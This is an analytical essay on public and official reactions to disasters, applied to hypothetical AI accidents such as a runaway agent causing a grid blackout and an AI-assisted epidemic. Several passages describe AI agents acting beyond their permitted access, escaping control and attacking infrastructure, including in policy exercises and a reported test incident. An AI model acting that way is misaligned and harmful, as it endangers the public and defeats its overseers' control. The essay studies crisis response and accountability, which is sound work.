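Democracies have this problem too. When the US Army was destroying its chemical weapons, its representatives said that none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and each time the Army said that nearby communities had been in no danger. Clarke worries that residents may not believe the Army if it ever has to warn them of a serious leak.

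### Who gains from belief in a fragile public

Fifty years of research has not ended the belief that the public will panic. Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, argues that the belief persists partly because some groups benefit from it. If the public is thought to be fragile, that justifies having experts manage emergencies from the top and leaving ordinary people out of the planning. She argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the belief suited organisations that wanted a larger part in managing crises at home, including the information technology industry, the intelligence and defence establishment, and security think tanks. She says few of them knew the research.

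A belief can be true and sincerely held even when the people who hold it benefit from it. Disaster researchers have interests too, and early on they tended to favour good news. Still, Tierney's list closely resembles the organisations a government would consult after an AI accident, which is worrying because many of them would be selling the remedy or asking for the powers to apply it.

### When secrecy and central control are right

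Central authority sometimes works very well. In early 1999, New York City's health department began writing plans for handing out antibiotics after an anthrax attack, and it used them in six situations in 2001. Blank, Moskin and Zucker (2003), in *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work*, credit the success to clear lines of authority, plain rules on who qualified, and cooperation with other agencies, including the police. They worked for the city and the CDC, so they were assessing their own organisations' performance. But more than 2,200 people received a full sixty-day course, according to the Center for Health Security (2022), and improvising neighbours could hardly have arranged that. The Coast Guard, a military service, also rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina.

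Secrecy can also be right. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Attackers could have used it to send people to fake copies of their bank's website. Kaminsky told the main software makers privately, and they released repairs together in July. Announcing the flaw before then would mostly have helped criminals.

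Elite panic is also difficult to test. Researchers usually apply the label after they know the danger was greater, or the public calmer, than officials had assumed. Case studies seldom include officials who withheld warnings about dangers that never materialized. Researchers also judge officials and the public by different standards. They stop calling a family's flight panic once they learn the family's reasons, but they call a governor's decision panic even when she was acting on reports she believed. Hardly anything officials did in New Orleans would meet the strict definition of panic.

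This problem gets worse as the theory gets broader. *Elite Panic* (Schneier, 2013) reprints part of an interview in which the writer Rebecca Solnit said that elites tend to believe human nature is selfish and monstrous. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that many of those who exaggerated the violence after Katrina were attacking the government for allowing it. His objection has some merit, since one of the columns that Tierney and her colleagues quote for its picture of anarchy also includes a complaint about "criminally negligent government planning".

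The decision to keep a postal sorting centre open during the 2001 anthrax attacks shows the danger of judging officials in hindsight. The Brentwood centre in Washington handled letters containing anthrax spores, and it stayed open for days after the letter to the Senate was discovered. Four of its workers developed anthrax, and two died. Congressional staff had received antibiotics earlier, and many postal workers concluded that officials cared less about them. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* instead attributes the decision to officials' reliance on the earlier cases in Florida and New York, where no postal worker had fallen ill. The spores in the later letters may have spread more easily through the air. The mistake was terrible, but officials could have made it without fearing the public.

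An observer can start judging officials during the event by looking at what they are hiding. Officials who withhold details of an unrepaired flaw may be keeping them from attackers, but people need to know if their tap water is unsafe. When officials keep a secret out of caution, they usually set a date or condition for disclosing it, such as the release of a repair, and somebody outside the agency knows the secret and can object. The observer can also compare what officials say in public with what they say and do in private. In January 2020, by Palladium's account, China's top health official was telling hospitals to prepare for the most severe challenge since SARS, while other officials were telling the public that sustained human transmission was unlikely. Such a gap may come to light only through a leak. Reports of disorder are easier to check, because a journalist can ask who saw the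 looting, where and when, and whether anyone verified it before pulling rescuers away.

Kaminsky's secret passes these tests. The Soviet silence fails most of them, and the order to New Orleans police fails the last. Brentwood seems to pass, though two men still died. The tests can identify officials who distrust the public, but not those who have simply misread the evidence.

### Officials who do not know the cause

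Nobody has seen a government handle a large AI accident, so the closest evidence comes from exercises. RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, ran one four times in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

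The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players more inclined to act aggressively.

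The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that ran them. In two of the four runs the players discussed the public, and in the first round they concentrated on preventing panic. Later they disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

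The exercise is better evidence of which questions officials would face than of how they would answer them. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Each session lasted two hours, and players learned the true cause in the second round, whereas a real government might not learn it for months, if ever.

Exercises with more officials suggest a different reason for keeping quiet. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and promoted the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and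 damaging a national asset. The players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They also had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. That reliance is a weakness, because AI companies disclosed some of their 2026 incidents late. The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

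Governments' plans have gaps in the same places. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the resulting plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national risk assessment still leaves out emerging dangers that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, which may exclude the most unusual AI accidents. The researchers listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as isolating a model or acting jointly with other states, and checked them against a range of imagined crises. Existing institutions could supply part of the response to biological and cyber attacks. They were much less ready for a loss of control over AI, and in some scenarios 12 of the 13 capabilities that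 the team had rated were indispensable. These results are preliminary, because no more than two people rated each capability and the other 52 have not been rated.

### Likely errors in the grid failure and the epidemic

In the grid failure, the most dangerous error would be to name a culprit too soon. Several governments would each hold part of the evidence, and each would be under pressure to tell its public who had caused the blackout. If one of them blamed a hostile state on the second day, it would struggle to ask that state for help on the fifth, when evidence in the logs pointed to a runaway agent.

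Premature reassurance is probably even more likely. Ministers would be tempted to announce that engineers had contained the agent before anyone could know whether they had. If the power failed again, people would have less reason to believe the next announcement, which might be a request to keep certain machines switched off. Officials might also shut down too much because nobody had given them a list of what to disconnect first. Some cities would move police from checking on stranded people to guarding shops, and with the telephones down they would have trouble verifying the reports that prompted the order. Officials could reasonably keep the agent's method of entry secret until companies had closed the gap, but it would be unreasonable to hide that an AI agent was responsible. Hiding it probably wouldn't work for long anyway, since operators in the other affected countries would have their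 own logs.

Past cases suggest that officials would say little in the first weeks of the epidemic. Doctors would notice odd cases, but their superiors would want to be certain before saying anything. Because somebody released the disease on purpose, the police would also have reasons for secrecy. Metro Times reported that in 2001 researchers said privately that everybody at the CDC was terrified of talking. The usual need to keep evidence from suspects wouldn't justify failing to tell doctors about the symptoms.

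Officials could also make the subtler error of trusting the first cases too much. Once doctors understand a natural disease, its risk generally stays the same, but an attacker can change the preparation between releases, as may have happened before Brentwood. Officials would do better to say how confident they are and that their advice may change.

Firm central direction would be much less of a mistake here than in the blackout, because someone has to decide who gets scarce medicine first. Such direction works better when people understand it. In New Jersey in 2001, frequent communication among postal workers, hospitals and health officials helped persuade a high proportion of exposed workers to start and finish their antibiotics, according to *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*. Forced treatment or isolation is riskier. In the nineteenth-century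 outbreaks that did lead to disorder, the way the authorities treated the sick may have contributed more to the disorder than the diseases did, according to Palladium's summary of Samuel Cohn's history.

Officials would also have to decide what to say about the AI system. They would have good reason to hide how the group got past the system's safeguards, at least until developers had tested other systems for the same weakness. If officials also hid that the system was involved, most of those developers wouldn't know to test theirs.

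## Who would be blamed, and would blame divide people?

After an AI accident, people would probably blame several parties at once, and the quarrel could last much longer than the physical damage. Sociologists have seen this happen in towns affected by oil spills and toxic leaks. With AI, many people would also blame the system itself. No court can fine or jail software, so that blame would shift to a person or company, though not necessarily the one most at fault.

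### Why some disasters set neighbours against one another

In an interview for Yeoman's *A Human Disaster* (2010), the sociologist J. Steven Picou contrasted natural and technological disasters. He said that people generally stop blaming God within a week of a storm and start to rebuild, but that after an oil spill they have somebody to blame, and nobody ever announces that the danger is over.

William Freudenburg, the sociologist who did most to establish the idea of the corrosive community, explained in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order* (1997) how contamination can split a town. Nobody can say for certain whether it has ended, so one family might stop eating the local fish while their neighbors think the fear is overblown, and each can find an expert who agrees. The company's lawyers try to limit what it owes, which often shifts blame onto the victims and delays recovery.

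Freudenburg also revived "recreancy", an old word for desertion of duty. *Risk, responsibility and recreancy* (Freudenburg, 2001) uses it for institutions that fail to do their job with the vigour that would earn the public's trust. An institution can be recreant without acting maliciously or breaking any law. Freudenburg connected the idea to specialisation. The statistical risk of death fell a great deal over the twentieth century, yet people became more worried about risk, perhaps because they now depend on specialists whose work they can't check. A fisherman who can judge the weather for himself still has to trust an oil company to crew its tankers properly.

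### What the Exxon Valdez did to Cordova

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Much of the research on its social effects took place in Cordova, a fishing town of about 2,350 people with no road out. *Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports that the herring and pink salmon fisheries collapsed in 1992 and 1993. Fishing permits worth $400,000 in 1988 were worth less than $70,000 by 2004. The cleanup also caused conflict between residents who took paid work on it and those who did not.

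Tens of thousands of people sued. In 1994 a jury awarded them about $5 billion in punitive damages, but Exxon appealed for years, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

In *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) tested whether the lawsuit itself was doing harm. Picou's team had been surveying random samples of households since five months after the spill. Their main measure was the Impact of Event Scale, which asks how often in the past week people had unwanted thoughts or feelings about an event. The researchers compared the lawsuit with lost work, distrust of institutions and fear of more spills in a single statistical model. Being a litigant had the largest indirect effect on distress. Stress over the case was the most important intermediate step, both to distress and to the belief that the spill had damaged the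 community.

Picou and Martin give average scores from several of the surveys:

| Year | People suing | People not suing | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 228 |
| 1992 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 163 |
| 2000 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 190 |
| 2006 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 276 |

In 1992, working in fishing and being a litigant predicted distress about equally well. By 2000 only being a litigant did.

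These figures can't prove that litigation caused the distress. People who had lost the most had the most reason to sue, and a job in fishing is a crude measure of loss. The scale may also reflect unhappiness from other sources, since even residents who arrived after the spill averaged 9.9 in 2006. The researchers were also hardly neutral. Exxon's lawyers had subpoenaed independent scientists for their data, and Picou and Martin call the company's legal strategy "relentless".

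Still, *Mitigating Litigating* (2018) reports a similar result from a larger survey of 1,216 residents of coastal Alabama, taken in 2013, three years after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill. Being part of the compensation process was among the strongest predictors of intrusive stress, along with lost resources, income and worry about air quality. BP had set up a $20 billion fund partly so that people could claim without going to court. Replacing lawsuits with a claims office may therefore not spare people the strain.

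Cordova held together as a community. In 2006, 64% of respondents said it was more fragmented since the spill, but 94% called it a good place to raise children, and a small majority said they were rarely bothered by the litigation. People's distrust was mostly of distant institutions. About 40% had no trust in the federal government, while 77% gave their relatives the highest possible trust rating.

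Natural disasters can also leave the kind of anger and distrust associated with technological ones. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a civil protection official with manslaughter because residents said the experts' reassurances had persuaded them to stay indoors. A court convicted all seven, and an appeal court later cleared the scientists. The sense of betrayal was much like Cordova's. Hurricane Katrina left similar anger because the Army's own engineers had built the levees that failed. Picou and Martin's comparison figures also show no sharp divide between the two kinds of disaster. Residents of an Alabama beach town averaged 11.4 on the stress scale eight months after Hurricane Ivan, while Cordova's residents averaged 10.1 two years after the spill.

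Some technological disasters leave little bitterness. The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators traced it largely to an Ohio utility that had failed to trim its trees and whose alarm software had stopped working without anyone noticing. The utility faced plenty of criticism, but power returned within days and people didn't spend years wondering whether the blackout was still harming them. Disasters seem to divide communities when the harm stays uncertain, people feel that a trusted institution let them down, and compensation drags on. Technological disasters have these features more often than natural ones, though nobody has counted them across a full set of cases.

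### How people fight over blame

Politicians have a strong reason to join the dispute over blame. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The tactics he lists include passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and keeping awkward questions off the agenda.

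Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) added that officials often prepare their defence before anything goes wrong, though excuses made afterwards are more visible. They can give a risky job to a separate agency or a contractor, or write procedures so detailed that staff can always say they followed them. An AI company may have good technical reasons to hire an outside laboratory to run dangerous tests, but the contract also allows the company to blame the laboratory if a test goes wrong.

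In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell drew on 15 cases to describe three ways people frame a crisis once it is public. People who want to limit the damage call it an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning. Defenders of the existing arrangements call it a serious outside threat that everyone must unite against. Critics call it proof that those arrangements were deeply flawed and an opportunity to replace them. Each account of the cause therefore implies a policy. After a blackout, for example, blaming a rare software fault supports a repair, blaming a foreign attack supports retaliation, and blaming reckless companies supports new laws.

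A government that blames the wrong group for a disaster can lose public support. Bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people in Madrid on 11 March 2004, three days before a general election. The Spanish government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible, even as evidence mounted against Islamist extremists. Many voters concluded that ministers were misleading them, and the government lost the election.

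*Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) describes how national, state and local officials each tried to shift blame to another level of government after Hurricane Katrina. The Los Angeles Times, in *Report Blames Katrina Response on Chertoff*, reported that Michael Brown, the head of the federal emergency agency, blamed much of the failure on Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans, both Democrats, while his superior, Michael Chertoff, told Congress that the agency's planning was at fault for much of it. President Bush received most of the blame, and *Blame Management* (2010) judges that his attempts to deflect it only made things worse.

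In *Attributing Blame*, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) used a survey experiment to test whether voters simply blame the other party. Respondents ranked seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. According to START, a polling firm surveyed 397 adults from across the country online in May 2006.

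Party labels led people to put more blame on the other party's officials, but not consistently. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) tabulates earlier experiments of this kind. It reports an effect in only five of 14 cases, and a weaker effect when people also knew the officials' jobs. In a related experiment, Malhotra's *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (2008) found that job titles shifted Republicans' and Democrats' views in the same direction.

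This is modestly encouraging, though a sample of 397 people, split among several versions, could miss smaller effects. Nine months after the storm, most respondents must also have known the president's party without being told. If the result holds for AI, telling the public early who was responsible for what would help. Few people could say how the duties of a company that develops an AI model differ from those of a company that deploys it, whereas most know roughly what a mayor does.

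### The nearest human

Another worry is that blame for an automated system's failure will fall on its operator, even if that person had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Three Mile Island is one of her main examples. When the reactor overheated in 1979, the operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. But the operators made bad decisions because they lacked accurate information. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the reactor, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks even though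 a pipe kept clogging.

Elish does not think every accident creates a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents in which an operator appears to have had a chance to step in.

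On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Within days, the police released video of Vasquez looking down, and their chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

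The aftermath partly supports Elish. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. But she was not simply a scapegoat, since investigators concluded that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, which had been streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named her inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had recently cut the crew in each test car from two people to one, although it is well known that people tend to stop paying attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails.

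Uber was harmed too. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and in 2020 the company sold its self-driving business. So Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than it fits the damage to reputations. Her evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, and there are counterexamples. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, people first suspected the pilots, but within months they were angry at Boeing, whose software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Even then, the only person prosecutors brought to trial over the crashes was a Boeing test pilot, and the jury acquitted him.

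### Blaming the machine

In many experiments, people don't excuse the machine, contrary to what Elish's crumple zone implies. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read stories about a driving mistake that led to a crash, and they blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same errors. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people divided responsibility between a human driver and a warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reported that people blame an AI more when they believe it has something like a mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

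Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided for itself in stories where money disappeared from hacked bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI's rating was 74 and the user's was 50. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, to gain influence, so choosing harmful means was apparently enough for participants to blame the AI more than the user. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, but didn't reduce how far they saw the AI as one.

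Other studies are less consistent. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people judged humans and machines about equally in healthcare, and a study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. In their own experiment, when the human and the AI swapped roles, people consistently saw the human as the greater cause, even when the act was the same.

Nobody can collect damages from an AI system, so *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whom people blame when they can't assign fault to the AI. The study asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about unintended harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. Then they learned that the AI wasn't a legal person, and divided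 the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36% blamed the AI. In the second, they often shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how it was measured.

That range is too wide to predict real verdicts, and the participants read short stories alone, without lawyers or other jurors. The stories also told them what the AI had decided, whereas after a real accident the public may see a video of a distracted driver months before it learns what the software was doing. But the experiment suggests that both findings could be true, because people may sincerely blame a machine and still leave a human to bear the consequences.

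### The candidates after the grid failure

Suppose the runaway agent in the grid failure had started in a test. A developer had built it, a contractor was testing it, and a utility had given an earlier version access to its control systems. At least five parties would face accusations, and every explanation of the failure would serve someone's interests.

| Accused | Accusation | Who gains if people believe it | Evidence that would help settle it |
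|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knew, or should have known, that the agent could do this | The utility, the contractor, rival developers, supporters of stricter laws | Results of earlier tests, training records, staff warnings |
| Utility | It gave the agent too much access and had no way to cut it off | The developer, the utility's political critics | Access settings, control-room logs, the contract with the developer |
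| Testing contractor | It let the agent reach the open internet | The developer, the utility | An exact copy of the test set-up, the developer's written instructions |
| Regulator | It approved the system or never inspected it | Opposition politicians, companies that had followed the rules | Inspection files, staffing, what the law allowed it to demand |
| Foreign state | It started the attack or steered the agent | All four of the others, and governments wanting to unite the public | Commands from outside, traced separately in several countries |

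The accusations are compatible. The agent might have been able to do harm only because of both a faulty test environment and careless access settings. Each defendant could then truthfully say that the blackout would not have happened without the other's mistake.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 set off much the same argument, though no AI was involved. Seven weeks later, the Spanish government reported that the grid operator had planned too little capacity for controlling voltage and that power plants had failed to control it as required. The operator and the companies that owned the plants blamed each other, while opponents of the government's energy policy blamed its reliance on solar power. After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, before anyone had traced the cause to Ohio, Canadian officials blamed a lightning strike in New York and then a nuclear plant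 in Pennsylvania, while American politicians blamed Canada.

The contractor would be especially convenient to blame because it would probably be small, unknown to the public, and dependent on the developer for future work. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in 2026 during an outside lab's test run, so an accident involving a contractor isn't far-fetched. Whether the contractor deserved the blame would depend on who wrote the rules of the test and who decided that the agent was safe to run in it.

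People could also blame an individual, such as the night-shift engineer who approved the agent's request for access. Journalists would find her easier to portray than a training process. She might have approved forty such requests that night, with ten seconds for each. Investigators would need to see what was on her screen to judge whether she could realistically have caught the bad one.

Blaming a foreign state would suit almost everyone who had to explain the failure at home. Companies could present themselves as victims, and ministers could ask the public to unite. That might well reduce conflict within each country while increasing it between countries. One government's accusation shouldn't be treated as proof. The case would be much stronger if operators in three affected countries independently found commands that the same outside source had sent before the agent began to act on its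 own. Finding the agent on foreign computers would prove little, since a runaway agent could have broken into those as well.

Courts might not settle blame quickly. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. Victims could still sue for negligence, but the defendants would blame one another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would let victims collect everything they are owed from any one defendant at fault. The defendants would still argue over their shares, but victims would not have to wait for that dispute to end before being paid.

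All this would probably not divide most people the way the oil spill divided Cordova, because the power would come back after a week and they would know what they had lost. The conflict would be worse for small groups with large losses, such as families whose relatives had died when medical equipment failed, and for towns where many people worked for one of the accused companies. It would spread further if experts could not agree whether copies of the agent were still running. People would then live with the kind of doubt that a hidden contaminant causes, and some would want to disconnect machines that their neighbours needed for work.

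People would at first disagree less about who was to blame for the epidemic, because a group released the disease on purpose. Anger at the group could unite people for a while. The argument over the AI developer's responsibility would come later and be harder to settle, because the company would have a strong incentive to say the group would have succeeded without its system.

### Correction or concealment

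Blame can lead to useful changes. Public anger at Exxon helped bring about the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, even as the lawsuits were wearing down the people of Cordova. Blame is most likely to correct a fault when it falls on someone who can fix it. After Three Mile Island, sacking the operators would have left their successors with the same misleading control room. The presidential commission criticised the operators, but one of its central recommendations was to design better ways for people and machines to work together.

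People are most likely to conceal what happened when admitting it would ruin them. A programmer who noticed a warning sign before the blackout might keep quiet if an email about it would get her fired or make her a defendant. Companies have similar reasons to say little, and Fischer and Presta note that companies now largely decide what to report and how. Lawsuits can help victims by forcing companies to release documents they would otherwise have kept private. But as Picou and Martin observe, courts often seal those documents, so other companies can't learn from them.

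Aviation deals with this problem by separating accident investigation from the assignment of blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it should not apportion blame or liability. American law also bars the NTSB's conclusions on cause from lawsuits for damages. Courts can still punish people and award compensation, but they have to reach their own conclusions. A "no-fault investigation" in this sense does not take away anyone's right to sue.

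Protecting people who report mistakes seems to bring out far more information. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that aviation staff could report errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Many of those reports must have been minor, and the increase doesn't show that flying became safer, but it does suggest that fear had been keeping people quiet.

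The case for copying this after an AI accident is strong, since several companies would each know part of what happened. An investigating body could require developers to keep tamper-proof logs of what their agents do, much as airliners carry flight recorders, and it could protect individual employees who explained their mistakes. The protection would achieve less without the logs, because investigators would have only employees' memories to rely on.

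There are good objections to holding a no-fault inquiry after an AI accident. Airlines and aircraft makers accept open investigation partly because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them, and because everyone can see the wreckage. An AI developer might resist one because it regards its model as a trade secret, and a government might resist because it regards the model as a military asset. A no-fault inquiry is also unsuited to deliberate wrongdoing. If investigators found that executives had hidden a known danger, or that a foreign state had launched the agent, the police and the courts would have to take over. Witnesses who expected that might say nothing from the start. The usual compromise is to protect people who made honest mistakes but not those who were reckless, though someone still has to decide who was reckless.

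Victims may not accept the arrangement. A family whose father died in the blackout could see an inquiry that refuses to blame anybody as another institution neglecting its duty. Investigators could reduce that suspicion by letting the family follow the inquiry and publishing the evidence as well as their conclusions. They would also have to tell the family plainly that the inquiry doesn't replace a trial.

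## Would people take the accident as a warning about AI?

Besides arguing over blame, people have to decide what the accident means for the future, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to what they will conclude. An accident's signal value is how much people see it as a warning of future danger, apart from the harm it did. A leak that kills nobody can have far more signal value than a crash that kills dozens.

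### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how new each one was and whether the people exposed to it could control it. Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two main scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. They scored high on unfamiliarity if they seemed new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both scales.

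Slovic argued that accidents have more signal value when the hazard ranks high on these scales. People understand trains, so a bad rail crash causes grief but seldom makes them expect worse crashes. A minor reactor accident can alarm a whole country because people take it as a sign of worse accidents to come. His main example was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time and probably caused few or no later deaths, yet led to stricter and more expensive regulation of reactors around the world.

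*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how alarm spreads. Reporters, scientists, campaigners and officials each pass on some facts about an event and leave out others. People then react, perhaps by avoiding a product or moving away, and their reactions do further damage, which makes more news. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four people died and 249 had measurable contamination, but about 112,000 people queued to be checked, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil refused the region's goods. The process can also dampen alarm, for example when journalists find an event too dull or too technical to cover.

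The theory explains reactions afterwards better than it predicts them. Still, Renn and colleagues (1992) examined 128 hazard events and found that the number of people exposed affected public perceptions more than the number of dead and injured did. If that holds for AI, a dangerous fault in a system with hundreds of millions of users could cause widespread alarm even if it hurt only a few of them. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that Slovic's scales explain average ratings of hazards well, but explain much less of why one person worries and another doesn't.

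Researchers have compared AI's perceived risks and benefits more often than they have placed it on Slovic's two scales. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 AI researchers to judge 71 possible AI developments. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the researchers did. Slovic had reported a similar gap over nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, surveyed as separate groups, both ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities, while experts ranked it twentieth.

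AI's position on the scales probably depends on what has gone wrong. A chatbot's bad advice is closer to the rail crash, since people use chatbots every day and expect mistakes. An agent that cuts off a power grid without being told to is closer to the reactor. Nobody can see the agent, its developers can't fully explain it, and copies may be running elsewhere. An accident like that could have high signal value even if few people died.

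### How far nuclear accidents moved opinion

Pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years before Three Mile Island, so we can compare public opinion before and after each major accident. In October 1978, the Harris poll found 57% of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants and 31% against. In April 1979, days after the accident, 47% were in favour and 45% against. Support had been 63% in 1975, so the accident sped up a decline that had already begun. By the early 1980s most Americans opposed new plants.

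Chernobyl was far worse, but most of the people polled about it lived far away. In an American poll by ABC News and the *Washington Post*, opposition to new nuclear plants rose from about two-thirds to 78% in May 1986. De Boer and Catsburg compared polls from several countries in *The Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy* (1988) and found that opposition typically jumped after the accident and then partly fell back.

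In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. In the following weeks the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries and found that 49% supported nuclear energy, while 57% said they had supported it before the accident. People don't always remember their earlier views accurately, so polls taken both before and after the accident are better evidence. In Britain, Ipsos MORI found 47% support for new nuclear stations in November 2010, 36% in June 2011 and 50% that December. Gallup found that 57% of Americans supported nuclear energy just before Fukushima, and the same share did a year later. Support fell to 44% in 2016, with no accident to explain it, and recovered to 61% by 2025.

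Opinion took much longer to recover in Japan. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* did not find majority support for restarting the country's reactors until February 2023, almost twelve years after the disaster.

So a serious accident has tended to move opinion by around ten percentage points. The effect has faded within months or a year or two in distant countries and lasted much longer in the country where the accident happened. AI may not follow this pattern exactly. In 2011, people in Britain could reasonably think that British reactors faced no tsunamis, but someone there who read about an AI agent causing a blackout in Spain might use the same underlying model at work, so distance would be less reassuring. But people who rely on that model every day have a reason to believe that the Spanish case was a fluke.

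### When a near miss makes people feel safer

Near misses are more common than disasters, so people could in theory learn from them with much less harm. But a series of experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues found that people often learn the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants, some of them from NASA, to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission had failed.

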